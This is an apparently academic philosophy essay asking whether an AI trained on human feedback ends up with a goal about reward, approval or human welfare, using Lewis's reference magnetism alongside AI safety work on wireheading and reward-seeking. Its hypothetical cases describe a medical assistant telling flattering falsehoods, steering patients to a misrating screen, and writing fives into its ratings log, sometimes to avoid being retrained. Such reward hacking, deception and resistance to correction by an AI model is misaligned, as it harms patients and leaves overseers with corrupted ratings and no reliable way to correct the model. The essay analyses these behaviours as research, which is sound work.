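# Whether reward or approval is a more eligible goal referent than human welfare

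## What makes something the referent of a goal?

Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. People judge what a system produces, and an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what they judged well. After enough training, the system may have something that deserves to be called a goal. Developers presumably hope that any such goal is about human welfare, meaning how well people's lives actually go. It might instead be about people's approval, or about the number that the training software computes from their approval.

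The referent of a word, thought or goal is the thing it is about. In one influential account of what fixes reference, the philosopher David Lewis held that it depends partly on the candidates themselves. Some things are fitter to be referents than others because they mark real similarities in the world, and Lewis called this fitness eligibility. If reward or approval is simpler and more clearly marked than human welfare, then the eligibility that gives an AI system's goal a definite referent may also make that referent reward or approval instead of welfare.

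### Training on feedback

The procedure is a loop. At its centre is a policy, which is the trained system considered as a rule for choosing outputs given inputs. In a language model the rule sits in billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. The policy takes an input, say a question, and produces an output, which a grader then scores. The grader may be a person, a program that checks answers, or a second model that developers have fitted to a stock of human judgements so that it predicts what a person would think. The score becomes a single number, the reward. An algorithm then changes the weights a little, so that outputs which earned more reward than usual become likelier on similar inputs and outputs which earned less become rarer. In the simplest version, the change to the weights after output y on input x is proportional to

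(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is the reward, b is an average of past rewards, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gave to that output. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights so as to make y more probable. Then the loop starts again with a fresh input, many thousands of times over.

No term in that expression stands for anyone's welfare or for a goal. Training changes what the policy tends to do. Whether the trained policy has a goal, and what that goal is about, are separate questions.

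Suppose a medical assistant answers patients' questions online. After each conversation the patient gives it one to five stars, and software turns the stars into reward. Welfare, approval (the rater's favourable judgement) and reward usually go together. For example, a patient with a rash hears about the right cream, the rash clears, the patient gives five stars, and the software logs a five. But a patient with a viral cold might ask for antibiotics, which do nothing against viruses and can have side effects. Declining serves the patient's welfare but may get two stars, while agreeing may get five, so the response that gets more approval can be worse for welfare. Reward can also differ from approval, for instance if a software fault logs a five for every conversation that ends before midnight, whatever the patient pressed.

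Suppose that after training, the assistant behaves as though it were pursuing a goal across a wide range of situations. That goal could be human welfare, approval or reward. In ordinary cases, pursuing any of the three would lead to the same replies, so we can't tell from those replies which one it is pursuing.

### Putnam's argument and Lewis's answer

Putnam (1980) raised an older version of this difficulty in *Models and Reality*, arguing that nothing about how people use a language could fix what its words refer to. He began with set theory. Löwenheim and Skolem had proved that any satisfiable theory of a standard logical kind has a model with no more objects than there are whole numbers. (A model is a collection of objects, together with an assignment of those objects to the theory's words, that makes the theory true.) But set theory implies that there are more real numbers than whole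 numbers. So set theory has models far smaller than anyone intended, and its axioms do not determine what "set" means. Putnam then extended the point to all of science. He argued that even if the theory included the correct value of every measurable quantity, unintended models would still agree with all of it.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought the argument could be made much more simply. It starts from global descriptivism, his name for the view that our words refer to whatever would make our total theory of the world true. Any consistent theory has a model. If the world has enough things in it, we can pair the objects in the model one to one with things in the world and reinterpret every word according to the pairing. The theory then comes out true, whatever the world is like. There are countless such pairings, so countless interpretations have an equal claim to be the intended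 one. It also follows that our best theory could hardly be false. Lewis found that conclusion incredible and looked for the faulty premise.

*Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) illustrates the problem by swapping the referents of two names, so that "London" refers to Sydney and "Sydney" refers to London. The predicate "is in England" is also reinterpreted, so that it applies to a thing just when the thing it was swapped with is in England. "London is in England" is now about Sydney, but it is still true exactly when London is in England, because London is what Sydney was swapped with. Reinterpreting every name and predicate in this way leaves the truth value of every sentence unchanged.

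An obvious reply is that something further must constrain what words refer to, perhaps a causal connection. Putnam answered that any account of this constraint is just more theory, and that its words are as open to reinterpretation as the rest. Lewis replied that this confuses making our account of the constraint come true with conforming to the constraint itself. Only the first is easy. If the constraint holds whether or not anyone has stipulated it, reinterpreting the sentences that describe it doesn't change which interpretations conform to it.

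Lewis placed his own constraint in the referents. As Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, put it, "It takes two to make a reference": part of the work lies in what we say and think, and part in the eligibility of the thing we refer to. Eligibility depends on natural properties, those whose sharing makes things really alike and which bear on what things can cause. He expected physics to discover the perfectly natural ones, such as mass and charge. Others are natural to a lesser degree, and he thought of the degree as a matter of how long a chain of definitions connects them to the perfectly natural ones. The silver things form a better class than the metal things, the metal things a better one than the green things, and the grue things come well behind. ("Grue" is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invention. A thing is grue if someone first examines it before a certain date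 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.)

Eligibility alone does not determine reference. Lewis weighed it against how well an interpretation makes our theory true, and he used this trade-off to explain why people had words for cats and stones long before they had any for the properties of quarks. The correct interpretation is the one that does best on balance. Lewis allowed that the trade-off is vague, and he accepted that this leaves some indeterminacy.

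Later writers call a highly eligible candidate a reference magnet. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, considers two interpretations that explain usage equally well and differ only in what they assign to one word. If the word still refers to the first candidate, and the tie breaks the same way in all similar cases, that candidate is a magnet. His example is Newton's word "mass", which fitted both rest mass and the quantity that grows with a body's speed. Physicists now use the word for rest mass, and Williams suggests that we read Newton as having meant that all along. Lewis used the same example to show that a word can refer equally to two things, so it does not settle how strongly eligibility affects reference. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, adds that we would rather read past scientists as having said false things about an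 interesting subject than true things about a dull one. On this view, a word can refer to the more eligible candidate even when another fits usage better, and an agent might be systematically mistaken about what its goal is about.

### The same problem for desires

A goal is not a word, and a policy may contain nothing much like a sentence. Lewis had a version of the argument for that case too. Set language aside, he proposed, and start with an agent whose internal states cause behaviour and respond to evidence. An interpretation of the agent is a pair of functions (C, V). C is a probability function over possible worlds, where a world is a complete way for everything to be, and it represents how the agent would form beliefs as evidence came in. V gives each world a score for desirability and represents the agent's basic values. Given evidence E, the pair ranks a piece of behaviour B by its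 expected value:

the sum, over all worlds w, of C(w | E and B) × V(w)

The pair rationalises behaviour B after evidence E if it ranks B at least as high as any alternative. The pair fits the agent if every possible course of evidence would lead the agent to a state that causes behaviour the pair rationalises. This standard is demanding because it covers everything the agent would do as well as everything it has done.

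It is still not demanding enough. Here, two worlds count as equivalent if the agent has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Lewis showed that swapping the C and V values of equivalent worlds never affects fit. For example, a patient with a cold asks the medical assistant for antibiotics. The assistant agrees or declines, the conversation ends, and the assistant never learns what happened next. For each reply there are then four equivalent worlds, which differ in whether the patient fares well and whether the patient is pleased. The numbers below are invented. The first C and V columns describe an assistant that values only welfare. For each reply, the last two columns swap the values of the world where the patient fares well but is displeased with those of the world where the patient fares badly but is pleased.

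| Reply | Fares well? | Pleased? | C | V | C after swap | V after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | yes | yes | 0.25 | 10 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Declines | yes | no | 0.15 | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Declines | no | yes | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Declines | no | no | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Agrees | yes | yes | 0.15 | 10 | 0.15 | 10 |
| Agrees | yes | no | 0.05 | 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Agrees | no | yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 |
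| Agrees | no | no | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

On the first interpretation, declining has an expected value of 10 × (0.25 + 0.15) / 0.5 = 8 and agreeing has 10 × (0.15 + 0.05) / 0.5 = 4, so the assistant declines. On the second, V follows approval exactly, with a score of 10 in every world where the patient is pleased and 0 in every other world. The expected values are still 8 and 4, and the assistant still declines, because its beliefs differ too. On the first interpretation, it thinks that declining pleases 60% of patients and agreeing pleases 80%. On the second, it thinks that declining pleases 80% and agreeing pleases 40%, so it wants to please people and believes that refusing them is more likely to do so. With another column for the number in the log, we could construct a similar interpretation for reward.

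The trick works generally because expected value depends only on the total probability of each group of equivalent worlds and the average of V within the group, and an exchange inside a group changes neither. New evidence doesn't help either, because any two equivalent worlds contain the same evidence, so whatever the agent learns will rule out both or neither.

The result has limits. If the assistant sees its star ratings, a world with five stars and a world with one are no longer equivalent and can't be swapped. This only pushes the problem back a step, since a patient may give five stars out of politeness, and a patient who reports a recovery may be wrong. Lewis also admitted that his model of the agent was crude. Among other things, it left out changes in basic values and limits on logical ability. He conjectured, without proving it, that a better model would face the same trouble. The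 argument also depends on the choice of decision theory. Schwarz (2013), in *Against Magnetism*, points out that it uses Richard Jeffrey's notion of expected value, on which choices are known not to fix a unique set of beliefs and desires. They do in Leonard Savage's rival theory, but only on the assumption that the agent has preferences over every imaginable way of attaching outcomes to circumstances, including choices that, for the most part, no medical assistant will ever face. Schwarz presumes that Lewis rejected this assumption.

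Because fit alone is not enough, Lewis added principles of charity, under which an interpreter credits an agent with beliefs and desires that are reasonable given its history. Charity, for Lewis, includes preferring more eligible contents. For example, an interpreter should take people to want a long life, rather than to want a long life if they were not born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were. His best-known illustration uses quaddition, an operation invented by Saul Kripke that agrees with addition for small numbers and yields 5 once the numbers pass some bound. Someone who has only ever added small numbers has done nothing to show that they meant addition rather than quaddition. Lewis replies that they don't need to, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" and so they mean addition by default. They would mean quaddition only if something positive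 in their words or thoughts made it so.

The worry about AI depends on a default of this kind. For Lewis the presumption is defeasible, so an agent can want an odd thing if something about the agent makes the more eligible reading fit badly. But where training leaves a tie, the more eligible candidate becomes the goal's referent without anyone having done anything to bring that about. In the table, unlike in Lewis's own examples, both readings are ordinary desires (wanting patients to do well and wanting them to be pleased), so ruling out bizarre contents like the Monday-birthday one doesn't help choose between them.

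### Scoring green against grue

Such comparisons require a measure of naturalness, and Lewis never worked one out. Williams reconstructs one using a canonical language whose predicates stand only for perfectly natural properties, with some basic logical vocabulary added. A property's degree of naturalness is the length of its shortest definition in that language, so a lower number means a more natural property. A toy measure of length is the number of connectives ("and", "or", "not"). If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, the property of having both takes one "and", so it scores 1. An interpretation's score is the sum of the scores of everything it assigns to the agent's vocabulary. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances a low total against fit.

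Williams does not apply the measure to green and grue, but doing so is easy. Grue is (G and T) or (B and not T), where G is green, B is blue and T is "first examined before the date". This definition contains four connectives. Colours are nowhere near perfectly natural, so G and B need definitions too, as does T. If these take g, b and t connectives, green scores g and grue scores g + b + 2t + 4, because T occurs twice, unless grue has a shorter definition that nobody has noticed. Every emerald examined before the date was both green and grue, so the two readings of "green" fit reports about those emeralds equally well, and the word refers to the property with the lower score.

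The same calculation works for goals. Let W be the welfare of patients and A their approval, and let T now mean "before 2030". Defining the goal of promoting welfare before 2030 and approval afterwards takes four more connectives than defining the goal of promoting welfare, and it also requires the definition of A once and the definition of T twice. An assistant that has shown no sign of such a change therefore counts as not having that goal. The calculation doesn't rank W against A, however, because that would require their actual definitions.

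It also depends entirely on the choice of basic vocabulary. Someone who started with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would define green as grue and T, or bleen and not T, so the four extra connectives would be in the definition of green rather than grue. Lewis avoided this by holding that some properties are objectively basic. But the definitions then have to be written in terms of physics, and Williams says he has no idea what such a definition of a shoe would look like. Welfare, approval and reward are surely no easier to define this way, which is one reason philosophers have proposed rival measures.

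### What Lewis actually held

Scholars disagree about whether Lewis believed any of this about the meanings of words. Schwarz argued that he did not, first in the draft *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006) and again in the published paper that grew out of it. Lewis's settled account of language rested on conventions. For example, English speakers try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and expect one another to do the same. On this account, such conventions give whole sentences their truth conditions, and naturalness has almost no direct part in it. Lewis also warned at the start of his paper on Putnam that he was accepting Putnam's focus on language for the sake of argument and would have preferred to begin with beliefs and desires.

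Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, answered with letters from Lewis's archive at Princeton. In a 1988 letter to Peter Forrest, Lewis called his view "inegalitarian-descriptivist". In 2001, the year he died, he told Mary Kate McGowan that fairly determinate content, of thought or of language, requires reference magnetism. Schwarz replied in *Lewis on magnetism* that the letters are compatible with his reading, since Lewis did think that naturalness constrains thoughts and that thoughts give words their meaning. He adds that the exchange of worlds permutes attitudes, not the referents of words. He also cites what he regards as the best evidence against his reading, a 1993 footnote in which Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible as referents "or objects of thought", and that the more eligible wins by default. The letters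 seem to show that Lewis endorsed magnetism of some kind, but they are less clear about whether it acted on words directly.

This hardly matters for goals, because both sides agree that Lewis applied the constraint to desires. Schwarz only doubts that he needed it. Schwarz observes in the 2006 draft that nobody has a basic desire for a saucer of mud, yet a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. Something other than naturalness must therefore help rule out the desire for mud.

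Weatherson draws a distinction in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that has more bearing on AI. He agrees with Schwarz that naturalness has no separate role in fixing what words mean, and holds that it matters because it affects what is rational to believe. Someone who has seen many green emeralds has good reason to think that all emeralds are green and no good reason to think they are all grue, so it would be uncharitable to credit them with the second belief. But the properties that are natural in this sense need not be the ones that physics treats as basic. People generalise easily about colours, which matter little in physics, whereas being an electron is about as natural as a property can be, yet is hard to generalise about without already knowing that it is natural. If eligibility follows physics, a short physical definition of reward would count directly in favour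 of reward as the object of the assistant's goal. If Weatherson is right, it would not, and anyone who thinks reward is more eligible would have to argue that an agent with the assistant's history could more reasonably have come to care about reward than about its patients.

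## Why might a trained goal refer to reward or approval instead of welfare?

The case for reward or approval combines Lewis's theory of eligibility with ideas that AI safety researchers developed separately. The argument below uses the medical assistant as its example and assumes that the assistant has a goal.

1. The assistant's training, and the behaviour that results from it, fit several goals about equally well, among them promoting patients' welfare, winning their approval and getting reward.
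2. When several candidates fit equally well, the goal refers to the most eligible one.
3. Reward and approval are simpler than welfare, closer to the training update along the causal chain, and better correlated with feedback.
4. Each of these advantages makes a candidate more eligible.
5. So the assistant's goal refers to reward or approval, and not to welfare.

Premise 3 is easy to support. Reward is a single number in a log, and approval here is a rating of one to five stars, while philosophers still disagree about what makes a life go well. A reply affects the patient's health first, then the patient's opinion, and then the reward that changes the weights, so reward is causally closer to the weight change than welfare is. Reward also matches the feedback exactly, whereas welfare and ratings can differ, as with the patient who wanted antibiotics for a cold.

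More accurate raters would not make welfare a more eligible referent than reward. If every patient judged their own health infallibly and the software never failed, welfare, approval and reward would be perfectly correlated throughout training, so correlation would not favour any of them. Reward would still be favoured because it is simpler and closer to the update. If this argument is sound, it applies even to careful training.

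### Pointing at a strawberry

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a page on the reference website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) imagined developers who want an AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it, one person places objects on the pedestal while another watches and presses a button whenever an object looks like a strawberry. Each press is the end of a long causal chain that runs from the farm where the strawberry grew, through the strawberry itself, to the watcher's judgement and finger. The developers mean the strawberry, but other concepts fit the examples just as well. A system that had learned "whatever the watcher takes for a strawberry" could make a realistic plastic strawberry, and a system that had learned "whatever presses the button" could build a small robot to press it.

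Yudkowsky argued that concepts from later in the chain account for the examples better than the concept of a strawberry does. Suppose the watcher slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The concept of a strawberry doesn't explain that press, but "whatever presses the button" does. The later concept also covers the strawberry examples, because strawberries are among the things that cause presses. If the system experimented by pressing the button itself with no strawberry in sight, the label would still come back positive, which would further favor the later concept.

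A goal can end up too close to the agent's inputs, and not only too close to its training labels. For example, a system whose goal is about images that look like gloves, rather than gloves themselves, can succeed by putting a monitor that shows a glove in front of its own webcam.

The page supports only part of premise 3, though. Yudkowsky's case for the button is based on accuracy, and he describes the model that includes the watcher's psychology as more complicated, so he expects trouble only once a system is intelligent enough to understand the watcher. One remedy he considers is to make the learner look for a simple or direct relation between strawberries and labels, so simplicity here favors the strawberry over the button. He worries that this remedy might fail because a capable learner could build a model of the watcher into what looks like an elaborate property of the fruit, but he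 doesn't think the problem is hopeless.

### Agents that want reward by definition

Work on wireheading reached a similar worry from another direction. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents modelled on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to show it anything. One of the agents maximises reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with its observations, so it can program the box to report 1 every time. Let p be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r̄ the reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), which generously assumes a perfect score if there is no box. The agent will therefore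 use the box once

p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

For example, an agent that expects a reward of 0.5 without the box will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that it has one. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent built to reach a particular goal would also use the box, because they had defined its goal in terms of what it observes. Only an agent that sought knowledge had a lasting reason to leave the box alone, because faked observations would teach it nothing about the outside world. According to *Delusion Box*, a reference entry on the idea, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

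The equations define the agent's utility as its reward, so no theory of reference is needed to settle what its goal refers to. The results describe what such an agent would do, but they don't show that training on human feedback produces one. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) still uses the contrast behind these results, distinguishing a system that earns a higher score by writing better summaries from one that does so by controlling the measurement.

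*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from its observations because nobody tells it. Its developers might send a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and leave the agent to determine what. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and nothing it observes can refute this. In the paper's words, the agent can never "disambiguate the message from the referent".

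This comes closest to the language of Putnam and Lewis, but here the referent is whatever the developers meant by sending the reward, and the agent does the interpreting. In Lewis's theory, someone else interprets the agent and asks what the agent's goal is about.

### Goals that go along with reward

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) considered networks more like current systems, which learn first from large amounts of data and then from human feedback. They suggested as a heuristic that, other things being equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They gave three reasons why a bad goal might correlate with reward. First, raters may have false beliefs, so that a policy earns more reward by being convincing than by telling the truth. Second, a goal may concern the feedback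 process itself, such as the number that a supervisor records. Influencing that process can earn high reward whatever the developers meant to reward, even if they specified the rewards perfectly. Third, some goals correlate with reward by accident. In one experiment cited in the paper, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Boxes outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered boxes in testing, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

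This heuristic ranks reward itself first, since nothing correlates better with reward. But the heuristic assumes other things are equal, and they may not be. Ngo and colleagues also add in a note that the correlation need not be perfect, because a policy might learn a goal along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where pursuing it isn't rewarded. They were discussing bad goals, but the medical assistant could equally learn to promote welfare except when patients ask for antibiotics.

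*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) presents a newer version of the idea. It treats a motivation as a pattern inside the system that favours actions the system expects to lead to some result, and argues that training strengthens the patterns that produce rewarded behaviour. A motivation to get reward meets that standard perfectly, while the motivation developers intended usually falls short because their rewards are flawed. *Physics of RL* formalises the further point that training on varied tasks may favour patterns that help in all of them, such as reward-seeking, provided that what the system learns on one task carries over to the next.

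However, other motivations can also earn full reward. The essay on behavioural selection gives as examples long-term goals for which reward is only a means, and combinations of narrower motives that together cover every case. It also acknowledges that training may stop well short of the optimum, and that developers might give the intended motivation an advantage by making it salient to the system.

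Nor does reward stand out among its neighbours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several goals that are plausible for the same reasons. In a basic training algorithm, what strengthens or weakens an action is its return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at that step, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the next two steps, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode. A system that cares only about the return on its current action then behaves just like one that cares about reward for the whole episode. So the conclusion that the assistant's goal is about "reward" would leave another tie to break.

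### What training produces and what a goal refers to

Most of this work is about learning. Yudkowsky talks of pointing, but he asks which concept a learning algorithm will acquire. Ngo and colleagues ask which goals a policy will learn, and the essay on behavioural selection is about which motivations training will strengthen. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) is closer to the philosophers, since it proposes that researchers use a distinction from linguistics and logic to separate the syntactic properties of goal representations from their semantic ones.

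The argument from eligibility conflates two claims. The first is an inductive claim about which dispositions training produces, that is, what the policy would do in various situations. The second is a claim about what the policy's goal refers to, given all of those dispositions. This second claim belongs to metasemantics, the study of what makes words and thoughts mean what they do.

For example, an engineer might predict that training will produce an assistant that would rewrite its own ratings if it could. This is an inductive prediction, which the engineer can test by giving the assistant the chance to do so. A philosopher who already knew what the assistant would do in every situation might still ask whether its goal was about ratings or about patients, and no further test of its behaviour could answer that question.

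The word "simple" also means different things in the two claims. Ngo and colleagues expect training algorithms to favour simple goals, and the essay on behavioural selection defines simplicity partly by how few of a network's parameters a motivation takes up. That kind of simplicity could affect which dispositions emerge. Lewis's kind depends on how long a definition is in natural terms, and there is no obvious reason why a training algorithm should be sensitive to that. A goal of helping patients might take up few extra parameters in a network that had already learned about patients from text, even though the goal's definition in terms of physics would be enormous.

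### Four cases where the goals come apart

Dispositions matter most in unusual situations, where pursuing welfare, approval or reward would lead to different behaviour. The table below shows what the medical assistant would do if it had only one of these goals, understood its situation and planned competently.

| Case | Aimed at reward | Aimed at approval | Aimed at welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rater's mistake.** On one screen, patients who mean to give one star often press five. | Steers displeased patients to that screen | Ignores the screen, since a patient who presses five by accident is still displeased | Ignores the screen |
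| **A flattering falsehood.** A patient with worrying symptoms would love to hear that nothing is wrong, and will give a rating before finding out. | Says that nothing is wrong | Says that nothing is wrong, unless the patient's later anger counts for more | Tells the patient to see a doctor |
| **An open reward channel.** The assistant can write to the ratings log. | Fills the log with fives | Leaves the log alone and goes on pleasing patients | Leaves the log alone and goes on helping patients |
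| **No grader present.** Nobody will rate the conversation and no software will score it. | Unclear | Still tries to please the patient | Gives the same advice as ever |

The last entry for reward is unclear because the assistant may have no reward left to pursue. Redwood Research acknowledges this ambiguity but thinks it quite plausible that such a system would act as though it were still in training, because it could not rule out that it was. It might then behave the same way in unrated and rated conversations.

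A single case can also mislead, because an assistant that wanted only to help patients might still fill the log with fives if it expected low ratings to make its developers retrain it into something worse. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking, given in a post on its alignment blog, covers this possibility. It applies to any model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards, whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to protect some other objective. Telling these two motives apart would take several cases, including some where the assistant had no reason to fear retraining.

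### What fit decides before eligibility

Suppose the assistant would fill the log with fives whenever it had the chance, knowing that this did nothing for anyone's health and having no further purpose. Fit depends on what an agent would do, so the interpretation on which the assistant wants its patients to do well already fits badly, and an interpreter can reject it without comparing the naturalness of reward and welfare. An interpreter could still defend the welfare interpretation by assuming the assistant believes that fives in a log cure people, but that would be uncharitable to a system with good medical knowledge. The most alarming scenario in the wireheading literature therefore doesn't depend on eligibility.

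Suppose instead that the assistant would leave the log alone, tell patients unwelcome truths and give the same advice with no grader present. Welfare then fits its behaviour better, and reward could be the goal's referent only if it were so much more eligible that this outweighed all the misfit. Lewis's trade-off allows for that in principle, whereas premise 2 uses eligibility only to break ties. The argument would be stronger if it followed Lewis here, since reward could then sometimes be the referent even where welfare fitted slightly better. But the trade-off is so vague that it is hard to say how much worse reward could fit and still be the referent.

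Eligibility matters most when an agent's dispositions are patchy. The assistant might be unable to understand that it could write to the log, or it might write to the log in one conversation and not in the next for no discernible reason. Welfare, approval and reward might then fit its dispositions about equally badly, and the choice between them would depend on eligibility.

It is less clear what would depend on that choice. If two interpretations agree about everything the assistant would do, its patients fare the same whichever is correct. One reply is that the assistant might come to act differently if it thought hard about what it wanted, which Lewis's simple model of an agent does not account for. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the earlier essay, concedes that the behavioral selection model also leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might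 be the main cause of AI systems' motivations. But what the assistant would do after reflecting is a further disposition, so a prediction about it again falls under the inductive claim.

### Which advantages count as eligibility

Premise 4 departs furthest from Lewis. He said explicitly that the constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill, concerns the referents themselves and not their causal connections to whoever refers to them. Having a short definition in natural terms is a feature of the candidate itself, whereas closeness to training and correlation with feedback are relations between the candidate and one agent's history. The number in the medical assistant's log is close to that assistant's training and far from a chess program's, but it is equally natural whichever system we are interpreting.

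So proximity and correlation may still matter, but they need a defence of their own. Someone who thinks that reference follows causal chains could appeal to proximity directly. Lewis preferred to put causes into the descriptions that people associate with a word, so that "beech tree" might refer to whatever causes people to use the word in a certain way. If goals worked like that, closeness to training would count only for an assistant that somehow represented its goal as the cause of its training. Correlation could matter by shaping the assistant's dispositions, which is the inductive claim. It could also matter if Weatherson is right about naturalness, since the feedback an agent has received may affect what it could reasonably have come to want.

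Simplicity is the only advantage in premise 3 that is strictly a matter of eligibility, and it is also the one AI safety writers disagree about. Redwood Research describes reward-seeking as a simple goal, while Yudkowsky thought the button and the watcher made a more complicated concept than the strawberry. Neither measured simplicity in terms of natural properties.

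## Is reward or approval a more natural property than welfare?

In Lewis's theory, how natural a property is depends on a particular kind of simplicity, which can be measured in several ways. These measures rank reward, approval and welfare differently, and some may not rank the three at all. Reward seems simpler than welfare because a number in a log is easier to describe than a good life, but it may not be simpler in Lewis's sense.

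### Definitions in the terms of physics

Reward does not obviously do well by Lewis's own measure, the length of a definition in terms of properties such as mass and charge, because a number is not a physical thing. The five stars that a patient gives the medical assistant might be stored as charge in a memory chip, as magnetised regions on a disk or as ink on a printout. A definition has to list these forms or state their shared function, which is to record the score that the training software uses to change the assistant's weights. To state that function in terms of mass and charge, we would need physical definitions of software, scores and weights. We could instead define reward as the charge in certain memory cells, but then the scores would no longer count as reward if engineers moved them to another server.

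The definitions of reward, approval and welfare may be nested, so welfare may not be the least natural of the three, even though it depends on people's minds and on how their lives go over decades. If reward is by definition a number computed from approval, then a definition of reward includes one of approval. Approval is a mental state, so its definition has to cover whatever in a patient's brain amounts to a favourable judgement, and whatever plays that part in a model that stands in for patients. A patient who approves of a reply presumably judges that it was good in some way, perhaps that it helped, so a definition of approval may also have to say what it is to help someone, which is a good part of defining welfare.

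There may also be no fact about whether reward or welfare is more natural. Williams leaves open whether degrees of naturalness put all properties in a single order or leave some pairs incomparable. If reward and welfare have no finite definitions in physical terms, there are no definition lengths to compare. If they do, we would still need the shortest definition of each, and showing that a definition is the shortest is much harder than finding one.

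The meaning of "length" is also unsettled. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, think it would be in the spirit of Lewis's view to have "or" add more length than "and", or to measure length by the number of states in the smallest Turing machine (an idealised computer) that prints the definition. The choice could matter a great deal for reward, if its definition is a long list of physical forms joined by "or". The first measure would make that definition even longer, but the second might make it short if the list is repetitive enough for a small machine to print.

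Lewis gave naturalness many roles besides short definitions, as Dorr and Hawthorne document. One is that natural properties make for similarity among the things that share them and dissimilarity between the things they divide. Reward does poorly on this test. A five written in ink has little in common physically with a five stored in a memory chip, while a five and a four in the same chip are nearly identical (101 and 100 in binary). Approval might do better than both reward and welfare, since two pleased patients are probably more alike than two fives, or than two people whose lives are going well in quite different ways. But the test is vague. Dorr and Hawthorne find it implausible that there is a definite answer to whether Bill Clinton is more similar to Albert Einstein than to Fred Astaire.

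### Starting from something other than physics

Williams considers three ways to keep eligibility without definitions in terms of microphysics.

One option is to allow perfectly natural properties at larger scales, wherever there are laws, causes and objective similarities, as in geology and biology. Reward might then count as more natural, because the update rule connects it to changes in the weights about as strictly as a law of nature would. Approval might too, because psychology studies it. It is harder to think of laws about welfare itself, as opposed to laws about infections or incomes. But Williams warns that even with the vocabulary of all these sciences, it's unclear how we would define kinds of artefact or rich ethical concepts. A reward log is an artefact and welfare is an evaluative notion, so approval may benefit most from this option. However, if psychology can supply perfectly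 natural properties, perhaps semantics can too, and reference itself might be one of them. The theory would then no longer explain reference in other terms.

Another option is to treat "more natural than" as basic and give up on measuring lengths. We could then simply hold that green is more natural than grue. The difficulty is that an interpretation assigns contents to many of an agent's concepts at once, and a ranking of single properties may not yield a ranking of whole interpretations. Williams shows this with three candidate interpretations of the words "rock", "tree" and "human". The same thing can happen with the medical assistant, because an interpreter who changes its goal from welfare to approval also has to change its beliefs to keep the same behaviour. Suppose the comparisons came out like this:

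| What the interpretation assigns | Most natural | Next | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's goal | Reward reading | Approval reading | Welfare reading |
| Its beliefs about what replies lead to | Approval reading | Welfare reading | Reward reading |
| Its beliefs about patients | Welfare reading | Reward reading | Approval reading |

The reward reading beats the approval reading in two of the three rows, the approval reading beats the welfare reading in two, and the welfare reading beats the reward reading in two, so no reading wins overall. Lewis could avoid this cycle by adding up lengths, but someone who starts with only comparisons has no numbers to add. On either approach, even if reward is a more natural property than welfare, the reward reading may not be the more eligible interpretation, because the beliefs count too.

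Williams's remaining option is to drop naturalness and measure the length of definitions in a more familiar language, perhaps the interpreter's own. In English, "welfare" and "approval" are one word each. So is "reward", but its everyday sense isn't a number that a training process uses to update a model. Most English speakers would need a whole clause to say that, while a machine-learning engineer would need only one word. The ranking would then depend on the interpreter.

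Williams objects that there is no good reason for English to settle what everyone refers to. Suppose French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer things than English speakers call green. Their word surely refers to a slightly bluer property, yet a theory based on English would favour green as its referent. Williams also imagines creatures who refer to things for which we have no words. AI systems might be a real example. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that two independently trained systems could converge on an internal distinction that has no adequate description in human terms. If the assistant's goal were about such a distinction, measuring eligibility in English would favour welfare or approval as its referent only because people have words for them.

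### Natural for physics and natural for induction

Weatherson distinguishes properties that are natural for metaphysics from properties that are natural for induction, which suggests a different test. A property is more natural for induction if an agent needs less evidence to form reasonable beliefs using it.

Weatherson has a further argument that this is the standard that matters for mental content. Lewis took the content of a belief to be a property that the believer ascribes to themselves. To believe that all emeralds are green is to take oneself to be in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has that property, so things that share it need not be similar in any significant way. By the standards of metaphysics, it is hardly more natural than the property of being in a world where all emeralds are grue. Yet someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably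 believe that all emeralds are green and not that all emeralds are grue, so the two properties must differ in their role in induction.

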